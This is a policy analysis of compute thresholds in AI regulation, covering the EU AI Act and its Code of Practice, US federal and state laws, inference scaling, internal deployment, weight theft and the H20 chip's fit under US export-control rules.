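Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the strictest class, models "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet this test. The developer can try to rebut the presumption but must supply evidence, such as benchmark results. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that pointing to safeguards is not enough, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep managing.

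The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to this class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many users it has. Inference compute is not on the list, although it affects several of the criteria.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. They must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by then. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

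The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, but Ansari still listed it as in force in September 2026. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they warned in a statement among the *AI Act Documents* that the threshold might soon no longer match that assumption. Raising the threshold would exempt some developers as training budgets grow, but it would also let more models that rely on heavy inference fall below it.

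### Which inference counts as training?

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that this wording could capture what makes reasoning models capable unless regulators interpreted it quite broadly. The Commission's guidelines, published later, in July 2025, do interpret it broadly, but only for compute used in development.

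Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 texts and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the texts are publicly accessible. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

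The exclusions are almost as important. Developers need not count:

- synthetic data that anyone can access
- evaluations, and experiments that only teach the staff something
- the training of a teacher model used for distillation
- the training of reward models

A developer that distils a stronger model therefore counts the compute used to generate that model's private outputs but not the compute used to train it.

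The Commission offers two ways to estimate the total. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. By this method, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the European threshold. The other counts six operations per parameter for each training token, and a developer has to add the compute for generating attempts in reinforcement learning. Either estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

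### What does the Code of Practice demand?

The European Commission describes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that risk assessment should include "the computing resources available at inference", as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

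An appendix makes this more concrete by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a developer must try not to underestimate the model, and must match both the expected use and the abilities of the people who might misuse it. The examples of how to do so include "adapting test-time compute" (test-time compute is another name for inference compute), better tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

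Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of a hundred. A tester who gives it five attempts will see at least one success only about 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who can check the results automatically and makes 250 attempts will succeed about 92 per cent of the time. If the developer can foresee such an attacker, five attempts are too few. But the appendix gives no minimum number of attempts or tokens, so how many are enough depends largely on which attackers the developer considers realistic.

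The Future of Life Institute found that developers reported some use of these methods, including flexible token limits in cyber tests and results based on five attempts in tests of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A flexible limit could still be low, so this is evidence that developers adjust inference compute but not that they use enough of it.

Ansari's word "silent" is therefore too strong for the European regime as a whole. The Code does impose a duty related to inference, but only for models in the strictest class, which they usually enter because of their training compute. A developer whose model is below the threshold can ignore this part of the Code, even if the model needs this testing more than a larger one does.

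### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report information, including safety test results, on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward this threshold. Caputo notes that the order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

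A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 H100s running at their rated speed and could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. The order concerned capacity for training AI, but the same chips can run finished models. A register of such clusters would have given the government some idea of who had large inference capacity, but not of how they used it. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

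California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure and is more explicit about what counts toward it. A developer adds the compute used for the original training run to that used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute has no equivalent of the Commission's rule on discarded attempts, so it is somewhat unclear how much of the inference done during reinforcement learning counts. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

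New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed that June would also have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would have included models whose own training compute was far below the threshold, but coverage would still have depended on how the developer made the models rather than on how much compute was used to run them.

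### A model below the threshold with very long reasoning

A developer might train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and sell it with a very long reasoning mode. In Europe it counts as a general-purpose model, because it can produce text and its training compute exceeds the Commission's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The developer must therefore document the model and follow copyright rules. But the training compute is only half the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer need not notify the Commission or assess systemic risks, however long the model reasons.

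A gap that small is easy to close with more inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most language tasks, one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute would replace one order of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, two to four times as much inference compute per task would close the gap, and reasoning models routinely use far more than that. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 20 to 400 times as much inference compute, if the gains do not stop first.

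The Commission could designate such a model if tests showed abilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But someone would have to run those tests and choose how much inference compute to allow, and the model might look ordinary if it were limited to short answers. Caputo also expected the fixed cutoff to matter more in practice than its status as a presumption suggests, because the Commission has limited staff and can most easily watch a few well-known companies. A small firm that runs a modest model with a lot of inference compute could go unnoticed for some time.

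The model is a factor of 20 below California's threshold, so SB 53 does not cover it. Ord notes that the EU could switch to judging models by their abilities, tested with a generous inference budget, without amending the Act, whereas SB 53 does not allow this. He thought that OpenAI's deep research, a system based on o3, might already outperform a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP despite being below that threshold itself. If so, the American threshold already excluded this kind of system in 2025.

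### A model pushed over by reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds reinforcement learning, training on one in ten of the attempts the model generates. The updates take 6 × 10²³ FLOP. By the usual rules of thumb, generating all the attempts takes another 2 × 10²⁴, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the European threshold. If the developer counted only the attempts it trained on, the total would be 8.8 × 10²⁴, and the model would stay below the threshold.

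The annex to the guidelines does not explicitly mention attempts in reinforcement learning. However, the developer generates them privately, uses them to improve the model and discards most of them, so they closely resemble the Commission's example of 100 texts. The natural reading is that all the attempts count and the developer must notify the Commission. But with a permitted error of 30 per cent, a developer this close to the threshold could honestly report a total on either side of it.

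The timing of the reinforcement learning makes little difference to whether its compute counts. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, including work after release, as part of the same model's life. A developer whose model starts below the threshold must keep counting and must notify the Commission if the model later crosses it. Reinforcement learning can also take a model over SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example when an original run of 8 × 10²⁵ is followed by 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning.

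The European rules are weaker when a different company does the extra training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would easily exceed that threshold if Cursor sold it in Europe, since most of its compute was used for Cursor's additional training.

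But a company that took a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and added 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would use only 28 per cent of the original training compute. The total would reach 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet the original developer would have stayed below the threshold, and the second company would normally not count as a provider. The model would enter the strictest class only if the Commission designated it.

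The one-third rule is based on the assumption that a smaller amount of extra training is unlikely to change a model significantly. The large gains from GPT-4o to o1 for relatively little extra training suggest that reasoning training fits this assumption poorly. The Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant, because it calls the rule an indicative criterion and says the rule may change as technology develops.

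### A strong model used only inside its developer

According to Ord, the European threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market. If he is right, a company could train a model with well over 10²⁵ FLOP and use unlimited inference to have it write code and design its successors. The company would have no obligations to the Commission as long as it used the model only internally.

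In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act could cover much of this use, though he says this is unsettled. The question matters even for models that reach customers, because companies can use them internally first. He notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's early 2026 estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

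The dispute matters less if a developer trains a model to sell in the EU, because the Commission expects notification and risk assessment to begin before release. The difficult case is a model the developer never intends to sell there.

Pistillo's argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with software, tools and permissions. The Act covers companies that put AI systems into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market, which seems to support Ord. But recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows the gap by treating a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

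A company's staff can do little with a model's weights alone. The model needs access to files, computers and other tools to write code or run experiments, so frontier developers will usually have built it into a system. Pistillo concludes that the distinction between models and systems would exclude few internally used models from the Act. He adds that excluding them would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on more capable general ones.

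The most serious difficulty for Pistillo's reading is that the same recital exempts a developer's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the Union. Pistillo cites the guidelines in support of his reading and quotes their reference to "internal processes", but leaves out this condition.

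A model that maintains the software behind a commercial chatbot probably meets that condition. One that runs speculative experiments on future models may not, at least until the company puts the results into a product it sells. Automated AI research lies somewhere between the two, and companies have strong reasons to use large amounts of inference compute for it.

The Act separately exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because a general model has many purposes and the Act treats research aimed at products differently. To decide what counts as scientific research, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines it as work under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year. Training a deliberately flawed model to study how deception arises would qualify, but using a model to improve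 the company's next product would not. But he notes that EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded research and technological development. A company could cite that definition to argue for a wider exemption.

Geography limits his reading further. A developer may put a system into service in the Union by giving staff in Paris or Dublin access to it. A developer that keeps both the system and its results in California has a much stronger case that it has not put the system into service there. But the Act covers foreign systems if someone uses their output in the Union, and Pistillo gives the example of AI-generated research sent to European staff. It is less clear whether code written by an internal model counts as such output once it is part of a product sold in Europe.

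Pistillo's reading is stronger for a system that European staff use to build or run a commercial service. Ord's reading is plausible for a model used entirely outside the EU, or only for research that has not yet contributed to a product. Neither reading is certain until the Court of Justice decides.

California's law, SB 53, is clearer. It covers a developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it releases the model. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and must regularly send the state summaries of those assessments. In Europe, signatories of the Code must report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but only if the Act covers that model.

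## What follows from the total compute spent on running models?

Deployment-scale compute is the total used to run all copies of a model, both for customers and for the developer's own staff. It affects how much work AI systems can do, whereas the compute used for one answer affects how good that answer is. Within weeks or even days, the total for a popular model exceeds the compute used to train it.

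### When does running a model cost as much as training it?

Suppose a model has N active parameters, trains on D tokens and later processes T tokens in use. Training takes about 6ND FLOP and use takes about 2NT. The two are equal when

6ND = 2NT, so T = 3D

The number of parameters cancels out, so a model of any size has used as much compute in operation as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

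A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token in use. Running it for 45 trillion tokens therefore takes as much compute as training it. At one trillion tokens a day, which is 10,000 tokens for each of 100 million people, usage reaches that total in 45 days. If reasoning multiplies the output by ten, usage reaches it in 4.5 days, and a year at that rate takes about 81 times as much compute as the training run.

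Several details shift the break-even point. Tokens that the model reads count as well as those it writes, unless the software has stored the results from an earlier request. Long contexts increase the compute needed per token. If post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, the break-even point doubles to 90 trillion tokens. It comes sooner when measured in chip time instead of operations, after 15 trillion tokens if training runs at 30 per cent of the chips' rated speed and generation at 10 per cent. None of this changes the conclusion much for a service that handles trillions of tokens a day.

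Ellis-Mohr and colleagues make a similar comparison with measured carbon emissions. Training the BLOOM model emitted 50.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including emissions from manufacturing the equipment, and each query emitted at least 368 milligrams. About 137 million queries would match the training emissions. A service with a billion queries a day would reach that number in a little over three hours.

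### How do developers divide their compute?

The break-even calculation compares use with a single training run, but developers also spend heavily on experiments. The most recent evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its planned share sale. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 per cent of this went on serving paying customers, compared with 44 per cent a year earlier.

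| Company and period | Training and research | Serving customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion, including internal use | at most $2.38 billion, plus up to $0.64 billion for free users | at most 27%, or 34% with free users |

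These figures are less precise than they appear. OpenAI's come from press reports, which Epoch AI says gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. Denain and Wu use a total of about $5 billion for the year. Anthropic's 2025 figures are based on projections reported late that year. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue.

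The first column includes some inference as well as training, so the second does not capture all inference. Research spending includes the inference used when Claude writes code for Anthropic's engineers and when models generate text during reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute among these uses. It reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, so the customers' share partly reflects a shortage of chips.

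Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $480 million. That is about 7 per cent of the company's combined spending on research and inference compute, and roughly a quarter of what it spent on serving users. Nobody has published an equivalent estimate for Anthropic. If final runs made up between 9.6 per cent of its research compute spending and the 22.6 per cent estimated for MiniMax, they would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, less than Anthropic spent on serving customers.

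Even that range is uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the estimate falls to about 12 per cent. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

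Compute budgets are growing fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when the total equalled about 20 million H100s, so OpenAI's share equalled 2 to 3 million. Serving one trillion tokens a day with the model in the example would take about 23,000 H100s running at a tenth of their rated speed, or around 1 per cent of that share. A company with that much hardware could make all its answers much longer, but would have to take chips away from research.

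### How many copies can run at once?

The chips that train a frontier model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends. Ord cites an estimate of "millions" of copies by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The number matters for governance because it determines how much effect a new model can have on its first day.

If the chips can support a million copies of a model, each working on one task, a hundredfold increase in inference per task cuts that number to 10,000. Ord concludes that the model could then be deployed immediately on only 1 per cent as many tasks as an equally powerful pre-trained model. He adds that one can also think of this as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly. Amodei put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times that of a person, so systems that needed this much extra inference might be no faster than people, or slower.

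The 1 per cent figure is right for a comparison with the same model at its ordinary setting, but too low for Ord's comparison, which is with an equally capable model that owes its ability to pre-training. That model would probably be larger and use more compute per token. In the first version of his essay, published by Forethought, Ord counts each order of magnitude of inference as worth about 0.7 orders of pre-training. By that rule, 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the pre-training compute. If the developer increased parameters and training tokens equally, the larger model would have about five times as many parameters. The smaller model with heavy inference could then handle about 5 per cent as many tasks as the larger one.

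Few users need the highest reasoning setting for every task. As Ord notes, a user can use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard maths problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger pre-trained model uses more compute on every task. If one task in a hundred needs 100 times the usual inference compute and the rest need the usual amount, average use only doubles, and the same chips can still handle half as many tasks as before.

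Figures for how many agents are running and how many could run cover very different things. Anthropic has stated that about 30,000 agents run at the same time on one of its internal platforms, which is not a company-wide total. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. That estimate assumes that all of the world's AI chips run agents, and no single company controls most of them.

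Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, because a chip has to hold the model's weights and the working data for each agent's text. Many agents can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own working data. This memory limit makes Ord's two descriptions differ in practice. An agent that makes 100 attempts in parallel takes up memory that 100 agents could have used, while one that makes them one after another uses much less memory but finishes much later. A single very long chain falls in between, since its working data grows with the text.

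### What if the first human-level systems are expensive?

If a system's ability comes from pre-training, its developer may be able to run it for much less than a person's wage. The developer could then deploy it widely at a profit and spend the profit on chips to run more copies. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this feedback loop at the start, because each tenfold increase in inference compute can make the system up to ten times as expensive to use. The first systems to match people at a job might therefore cost more than the people who do it.

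Machines may be able to do a job before they can do it as cheaply as people. This has already happened on a small scale with o3, whose high setting cost some 900 times as much per ARC puzzle as ARC Prize had paid people. Ord suggests that a period when people are still cheaper would give researchers time to study the systems for safety, and policymakers a chance to see them demonstrated, before the systems transformed the economy.

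How long the period lasts depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a system costs $500 to do work that a person does in an hour for $50. If the cost of a given capability falls fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate, the system will cost the same as the person after about 17 months. If it falls tenfold a year, that will take 12 months. A legislature could hold hearings in that time but might not pass a law.

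A high price also deters some buyers more than others. A law firm has little reason to pay $500 for work that its staff do for $50, but an AI company might pay it for research that puts it ahead of its rivals, especially if it can't hire enough good researchers. An AI developer could therefore automate some of its own work well before most customers would find the system worth buying. Customers with more money would also get better answers. Ord points out that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

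Ord also expected inference scaling to make the business less like software, where developing a product costs a lot but serving another customer costs little. Higher costs per customer would weaken economies of scale and perhaps leave room for smaller firms. Anthropic's accounts so far are evidence against this. Tom's Hardware calculated that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Part of that margin may be due to scarce capacity, which lets a seller charge more, so it may shrink as new data centres open.

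### Stolen weights and open weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. Ord considers a future in which training compute stays at about GPT-5's level while inference per task grows a hundredfold. Inference would then make up most of the cost of using the model on a large scale, so stealing the weights would save relatively little.

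The break-even formula shows what share of the compute a thief saves by stealing a model instead of training it. Training a model on D tokens and then processing T tokens with it takes 1 + T/(3D) times the compute of the training run. The theft saves only the training run, which is 1/(1 + T/(3D)) of the total. The table gives this share for the model with 15 trillion training tokens, assuming that an operation costs the same in training and in use.

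| Tokens the thief wants to process | Saving if theft replaces the final run | Saving if theft also replaces research costing nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 450 billion | 99% | 99.9% |
| 45 trillion | 50% | 91% |
| 4,500 trillion | 1% | 9% |

The last row corresponds to 450 days of use at ten trillion tokens a day. It supports Ord's argument in the case of a thief who wants to run a global service. But the right-hand column shows that Ord may understate the value of the weights, because the weights also contain the results of experiments done before the final run. OpenAI's total research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as the final runs. Without the weights, a thief might not have needed to repeat all of that work, since much of it failed and some of the lessons become public. Denain and Wu make the related point that a competitor who learns what works can reproduce a model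 for a fraction of the original cost.

Ord's scenario also depends on training compute levelling off, but Epoch AI expected OpenAI's training compute to grow again after GPT-5. Each increase makes the weights more valuable.

Ord makes much the same argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users who download a model that relies on long reasoning have to pay for that reasoning, so the model is less attractive than an equally capable one whose developer paid for the ability in training. Ord expects open-weight models to become somewhat less useful, and also somewhat less worrying as a way for dangerous capabilities to spread.

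Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that safeguards on individual models work only if the strongest closed models stay ahead of the open ones, and that inference narrows that lead. A malicious user who can make an open model capable enough doesn't need to bypass the safeguards on a closed one.

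The disagreement is mostly about which user they have in mind. Ord mainly considers people who want to use a model widely, and he makes an exception for someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. That person is in the top row of the table, where having the weights saves almost the entire cost and inference is affordable even at 10,000 times the ordinary amount per answer. For this kind of misuse, protecting weights and deciding which ones to publish therefore remain as important as before, and perhaps become more important, because the models that matter now include weaker ones. The exception matters less when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

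### Falling inference prices

Prices have fallen fast enough to offset a large increase in inference per task within a few years. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. He also cites an analysis by Scher that found a factor of about 82 for the price per million tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report a much slower fall of 90 per cent over 18 months, or a factor of about 4.6 a year.

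| Yearly fall in price | Time until a hundredfold increase costs the same as before |
|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 3 years |
| 9-fold | 2 years and 1 month |
| 50-fold | 14 months |

The fastest rates are the least reliable, as the effect of o1 on Ruiloba Portilla's estimates showed. Anthropic's recent figures are more modest. The company claims that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. But these figures compare each model with its immediate successor, which may also be more capable.

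A lower price doesn't always mean that the same chips can run more copies of a model. If a company cuts its profit margin, customers pay less but each task takes as much compute as before. Better chips and more efficient software do increase the number of copies, and they also make old models cheaper to run, which helps people running stolen or open weights. A new model that needs fewer tokens helps only those who have it. Someone who stole its predecessor still needs as many tokens as before.

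Lower prices have not reduced total compute either. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare this to the nineteenth century, when more efficient engines led people to burn more coal. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while each task has become cheaper. Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to protect ordinary users even if compute becomes scarce, because small, cheap models will quickly match today's best ones. For governance, this means a capability that only a few can afford this year may soon be widely available.

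### Risks from many copies and risks from one

Some risks depend on how much AI work an actor can do in total, and automated AI research is the clearest case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the company's business plan. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed. This would be equivalent to 50 million people thinking at normal speed. If each task took 100 times as much inference as the forecast assumed, the equivalent would fall to 500,000 people. The company could make up some of the difference by moving chips from other work, but human and AI researchers also need chips for their experiments.

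The forecast assumes large gains in algorithms and specialised inference chips, so it does not describe what companies can do now. But it shows why regulators can learn little about this risk from a training-compute figure. If two companies trained identical models, the one with ten times the inference capacity could do ten times as much research with its model.

Large numbers of interacting agents create other problems. Goemans and colleagues describe a "collective capability" that nobody can predict by testing one model. If most agents run on the same few models, a small flaw can affect all of them at once. In financial markets, one agent's mistake can set off a cascade of reactions from others. These failures don't require an especially capable model, so models far below any training threshold could cause them. The world's chips could also run efficient open models in the largest numbers.

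Other risks depend on the best result one copy can produce. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs only one working design, so a million more copies of the model add little. A limit on total inference would barely affect someone who needs only a few answers, unless it was so low that it also stopped ordinary use. To judge this risk, a regulator needs to know what a single copy can do with a large inference budget.

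Cyberattacks depend on both peak ability and the number of agents running at once. Finding one serious flaw in a widely used program depends on peak ability, and may take an agent long reasoning and many attempts. Attacking thousands of organisations before they repair the flaw takes many agents working at once. AI research also depends on both. A million copies of a model that can't design a useful experiment won't achieve much, but once the model is good enough, the amount of research depends on how many chips the company can spare to run it. Proposals to track or cap inference capacity are meant to control that number.

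## Why did the H20 become an export-control dispute?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The officials who wrote the restrictions were thinking mainly of training, but the restrictions also affect how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run. In late 2023, Nvidia designed a chip for Chinese buyers, the H20, that stayed just within the limits. It performs operations about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's H100, which the rules keep out of China, but it can generate text for a single user slightly faster. This advantage attracted little political attention until the arrival of reasoning models, which can solve harder problems by writing longer answers.

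### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model answers a question in two phases, the first of which is reading the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load a block of the model's weights from memory once and apply it to all the tokens in parallel. The time this takes depends mostly on the chip's processing rate, the number of operations it performs per second.

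The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read all the active weights from memory again, but it performs only about two operations with each, so its processing units are idle most of the time. The speed of writing therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

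A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 70 gigabytes of weights, and a chip must read all of them to generate each token. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens per second. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and can generate at most 48. The H20's 19 per cent lead is close to the estimate of over 20 per cent in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published shortly before mass production began.

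Processing a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The H20, rated at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, takes 4.7 seconds to do this, while the H100, rated at 1,979 trillion, takes 0.7 seconds. Which chip finishes a whole task first depends on the length of both the prompt and the output.

| Task for one user | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read 10,000 tokens, write 1,000 | 22.2 seconds | 21.6 seconds |
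| Read 1,000 tokens, write 10,000 | 175 seconds | 209 seconds |

The H20 does best when a short question leads to a long chain of reasoning, which is how people often use reasoning models. It has no advantage when a user asks for a short summary of a long document.

In training, as in reading a prompt, the chip processes many tokens each time it loads the weights. If a developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, the run would take 18 days on H100s and 123 days on H20s.

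### Serving many users at once

Companies usually serve many users in a batch, so that a chip reads the weights once to write the next token of every answer in the batch. Each additional answer adds almost no time until the operations take as long as reading the weights.

For a model with N parameters at one byte each, a chip with bandwidth B needs N/B seconds to read the weights. If it performs C operations per second, it needs 2Nb/C seconds to write one token for each of b answers. The two times are equal when

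b = C/(2B)

The size of the model cancels out. The H20 reaches its processing limit at about 37 parallel answers and the H100 at about 295.

| Answers in parallel | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| 295 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 answers. At 295, it writes almost seven times as much.

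These figures assume short texts. Each answer's working data, known as the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. Somala points out in *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that in long texts this data can take up more memory than the weights. The chip also has to reread it for every token.

The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, so loading the 70-gigabyte model leaves 26 gigabytes free on the H20 and 10 on the H100. If each token adds 160 kilobytes of working data, a 10,000-token answer takes up 1.6 gigabytes. The H20 then has room for 16 such answers at once and the H100 for six, which is too few to bring either chip near its processing limit. The H20 would generate about 670 tokens a second in total and the H100 about 250.

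The single-chip comparison exaggerates the gap, because companies usually split a model of this size over several chips. When eight chips in a server share one copy of the weights, each has much more spare memory, and the H20 and H100 would be roughly level at this length. The comparison also depends on software. Somala reports that multi-head latent attention, a technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reduces the working data by more than 90 per cent. With a tenth of the working data, a single H100 in the same example would write about 2,600 tokens a second and an H20 about 2,100.

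The claim that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100 "at inference" therefore holds mainly for small batches. A company that serves short answers to millions of people would strongly prefer H100s. The H20 is most competitive for long reasoning, especially when the user needs an answer quickly.

### How the H20 fitted under the limits

Before the H20, Nvidia designed the H800, a modified H100 that it could still export to China under the American rules of October 2022. According to Somala, those rules set thresholds for a chip's processing rate and the speed of its connections to other chips. The United States stopped H800 sales to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

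The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rewrote the thresholds that month. The new rule measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 again counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way, so a chip's TPP is its advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. Weighting by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting a different number format. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations or 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a TPP of 2,368. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

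The rule's other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the processing die in square millimetres. If the rule limited only TPP, a manufacturer could divide a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed below the limit. The small chips would still have a high performance density.

| TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Need a licence, which the Bureau normally denies |
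| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Need a licence, which the Bureau normally denies |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Exporter must notify the Bureau, which can object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exporter must notify the Bureau, which can object |

The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 2.9. That is below the limit of 3.2, and its TPP of 2,368 is below the limit of 2,400, so it avoided even the duty to notify. That duty would have applied if the chip had been 1.4 per cent faster. Patel and colleagues had believed the new rule closed every loophole they could think of, and were surprised by how precisely Nvidia had designed its new chips around both limits.

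Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could cut the processing rate by 85 per cent and still fit faster memory than the H100 had. The Bureau explained the wider thresholds as a way to cover chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". It also mentioned China's use of chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models, so training was not its only concern.

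### From free sale to licences

Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. Demand rose after DeepSeek released its models. By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each.

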